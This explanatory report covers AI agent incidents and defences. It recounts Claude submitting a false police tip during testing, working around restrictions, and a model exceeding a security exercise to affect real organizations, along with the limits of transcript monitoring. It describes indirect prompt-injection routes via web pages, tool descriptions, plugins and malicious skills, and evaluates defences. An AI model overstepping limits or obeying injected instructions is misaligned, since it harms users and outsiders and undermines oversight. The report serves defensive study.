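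Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in the second week of October. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". When officers searched the site's records, they found that the tip had gone to spam and had never been forwarded for investigation, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the spam filter had let the tip through, a detective might have spent days on it.

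The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny reports that they didn't prohibit submitting forms, even though the company that wrote them studies this kind of failure. A list of forbidden actions can have gaps for the same reason a list of tools can.

Most of the usual limits would also have failed to stop the tip. The form needed no account, so permission scopes didn't apply, and it involved no spending, so a cap wouldn't have helped. The page seems to have offered no dry run. A sandbox connected to the live web would have let the form through. A person who had to approve every form would probably have stopped it, as would a rule that the agent could read pages but send nothing. However, the read-only rule would also have blocked many of the tasks the model was there to try.

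Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It says the police tip was different, because Claude appears to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. Users often want an agent that keeps trying, and ClawBench's agents failed many tasks because they stopped just before the last click. Training has to teach a model to tell a broken button from a deliberate refusal, even though the two can look similar on the screen.

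#### Why did it take so long to find?

Anthropic was searching its records during those weeks, but mainly for more serious incidents. After an evaluation partner's configuration mistake came to light, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, and reported three incidents on 30 July. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip.

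Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 77 years. Companies that run agents on this scale therefore have to use AI to check the transcripts, but a search that ranks cases by severity may miss a short, polite message on a web form.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It has also moved some public tests offline and is moving internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment. Its new tools blocked every reported case when the company tried them, but this is limited evidence because Anthropic already knew about those cases and the next failure may look different. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which does independent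 oversight of AI, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for outside verification.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its practice then. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because the task was to break into something and the testers had switched off the safeguards that general-release models have. But the incident does show that simulating the target gives little protection when the model can also reach the real internet.

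### Hostile instructions in pages, tools and skills

Nobody was trying to mislead the agent in these incidents, but often somebody will be. A language model receives its user's request, the tool definitions and the contents of web pages as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a page for an instruction. An attacker can exploit this without contacting the agent, just by putting text where the agent will read it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

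In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding agent with web access and a shell to find a popular Python project and set it up. An attacker has added an instruction to the project's documentation for any AI reading it to download and run a file. If the agent treats the instruction as part of its task, the file runs on the user's computer. With only a search tool, the same agent could have given a misleading answer but couldn't have run anything. The survey recommends that developers treat the model as an untrusted code generator and assume it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

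Tool descriptions are a more direct route, because the harness places them in the prompt alongside the developer's own instructions. A dishonest server owner could describe a calendar tool accurately and add that the agent should first pass it the user's recent emails. Reviewing the server once isn't enough, because MCP lets its owner change the tools later. Plugins can also contain malicious code. Dehghantanha describes a "Calculator" plugin that does sums until a certain prompt appears, then takes unauthorized actions with the agent's privileges. Honest developers can also leave vulnerabilities in their code, and one earlier study in the survey found 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks that could let an attacker run code.

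Skills combine both dangers because they contain instructions and scripts. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that attackers got nearly 1,200 malicious skills into a major marketplace for agents in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. The skills stole API keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets on a large scale.

The risk to a user depends on the share of skills that are bad, and the 1,200 figure is only a count. Among the roughly two million public skills that SkillsBench counted, 1,200 would be 0.06%. In a marketplace of 20,000, it would be 6%, and an agent that installed ten skills at random would have a 46% chance of picking at least one bad one (1 − 0.94¹⁰). But agents don't choose at random, and an attacker can make a skill rank highly in search by writing a description that matches popular requests.

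### How well do the defences work?

Most tasks depend on outside information, so an agent can't guard against hostile instructions by ignoring everything except the user's own words. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to book a table using an email address and password stored in a file on the user's computer. The booking page contains a hostile instruction. A defence that trusts only the user's request blocks the booking because the password came from a file. A defence that discards any page with a suspicious sentence also blocks it, because the agent can't see the form.

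ATrust starts by trusting only the user's request. Each time a tool returns text, a small language model divides it into pieces and uses the trusted material to label each piece as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust then adds a condensed version of the related pieces to the trusted material, which the agent uses to choose its next step. This should filter out both the hostile instruction in the booking page and a harmless advertisement, because neither has anything to do with booking a table.

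Zhang and Lu tested ATrust on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 attacks. AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 attacks, and its tasks are harder to defend because they often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions it finds along the way, such as entering a verification code. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, ATrust reduced the share of successful attacks from 37.80% to 4.37%, and the agent also completed more of its tasks. An agent using CaMeL, an earlier defence that bases its rules mainly on the user's request, completed none of the AgentDyn tasks.

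To compare defences on both counts, Zhang and Lu measure the distance from an ideal agent, which completes every task and never falls for an attack:

d = √(ASR² + (1 − UA)²)

ASR is the share of attacks that succeed, and UA is the share of tasks the agent completes while under attack. An agent that does nothing has ASR = 0 and UA = 0, so its distance from the ideal (ASR = 0, UA = 1) is 1. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, ATrust reduced ASR from 50.19% to 3.61%, with a UA of 46.20%. Its distance is about 0.54, and nearly all of that comes from unfinished tasks.

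A success rate of 4.37% is still high for an agent that reads the open web all day. If each attack had that chance independently, 16 attacks would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9563¹⁶). The tests mostly used older models, so the rates for current ones could be quite different.

Xiong and colleagues did better on this measure. No attack succeeded against SecureGARD on the AgentDojo, AgentDyn or ASB benchmarks, even though they had developed its rules only on AgentDojo tasks. But even if 560 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.5% by the usual rule of thumb (3/560). That rule also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, while a real attacker can study the defence and design a new kind of attack.

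ATrust also assumes that tools and their providers are honest and that only the data they return may be hostile. It therefore doesn't protect against malicious skills in a marketplace. For that, users depend on code review, sandboxing, and keeping passwords out of the agent's reach. An attack that fits the task may also be hard to catch. For example, an instruction to send a deposit to a particular account is relevant to booking a table, whether it comes from the restaurant or a thief.

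### Should agents have open-ended actions in ordinary use?

Supporters of open-ended actions point out that strong models completed far more office work with a shell than with typed tools, and that no catalogue will include every service a person might want. Restricting an agent to a few tools doesn't by itself make it safe, since an agent that can only read and send email can still leak a mailbox. People also give human assistants open-ended tasks without listing the permitted actions, and rely on judgement, limited budgets and the chance to correct mistakes. On this view, developers should improve the models and the limits on the effects of their actions, and accept some errors in return for agents that can deal with the unexpected.

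Opponents can reply that a human assistant who sends the police a false tip is one identifiable person who can explain it and be dismissed, whereas a model's mistake can recur in thousands of copies before anyone notices. Most users can't read a shell command well enough to judge whether to approve it, and the people harmed may be outsiders who never agreed to take part. Anthropic has security staff and can scan hundreds of millions of transcripts, yet it decided that its monitoring wasn't ready for evaluations on the live internet, and households have no such monitoring.

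Both sides could accept a shell in a sandbox that holds only copies and no passwords, and Mak and colleagues recommended the shell for companies that can isolate the code. The disagreement is about agents connected to a person's actual mailbox, bank and browser, where isolation would defeat the purpose. For these agents, the case for open-ended action is much stronger for reading and calculating than for sending and paying. An agent could use whatever code it likes to compare 50 restaurants, then book one through a step that shows the user the time, the terms and the $40 deposit. The user would confirm once instead of 64 times. However, this would require software that can detect which step commits the user to something, and on an unfamiliar website a button marked "Continue" may submit the payment.
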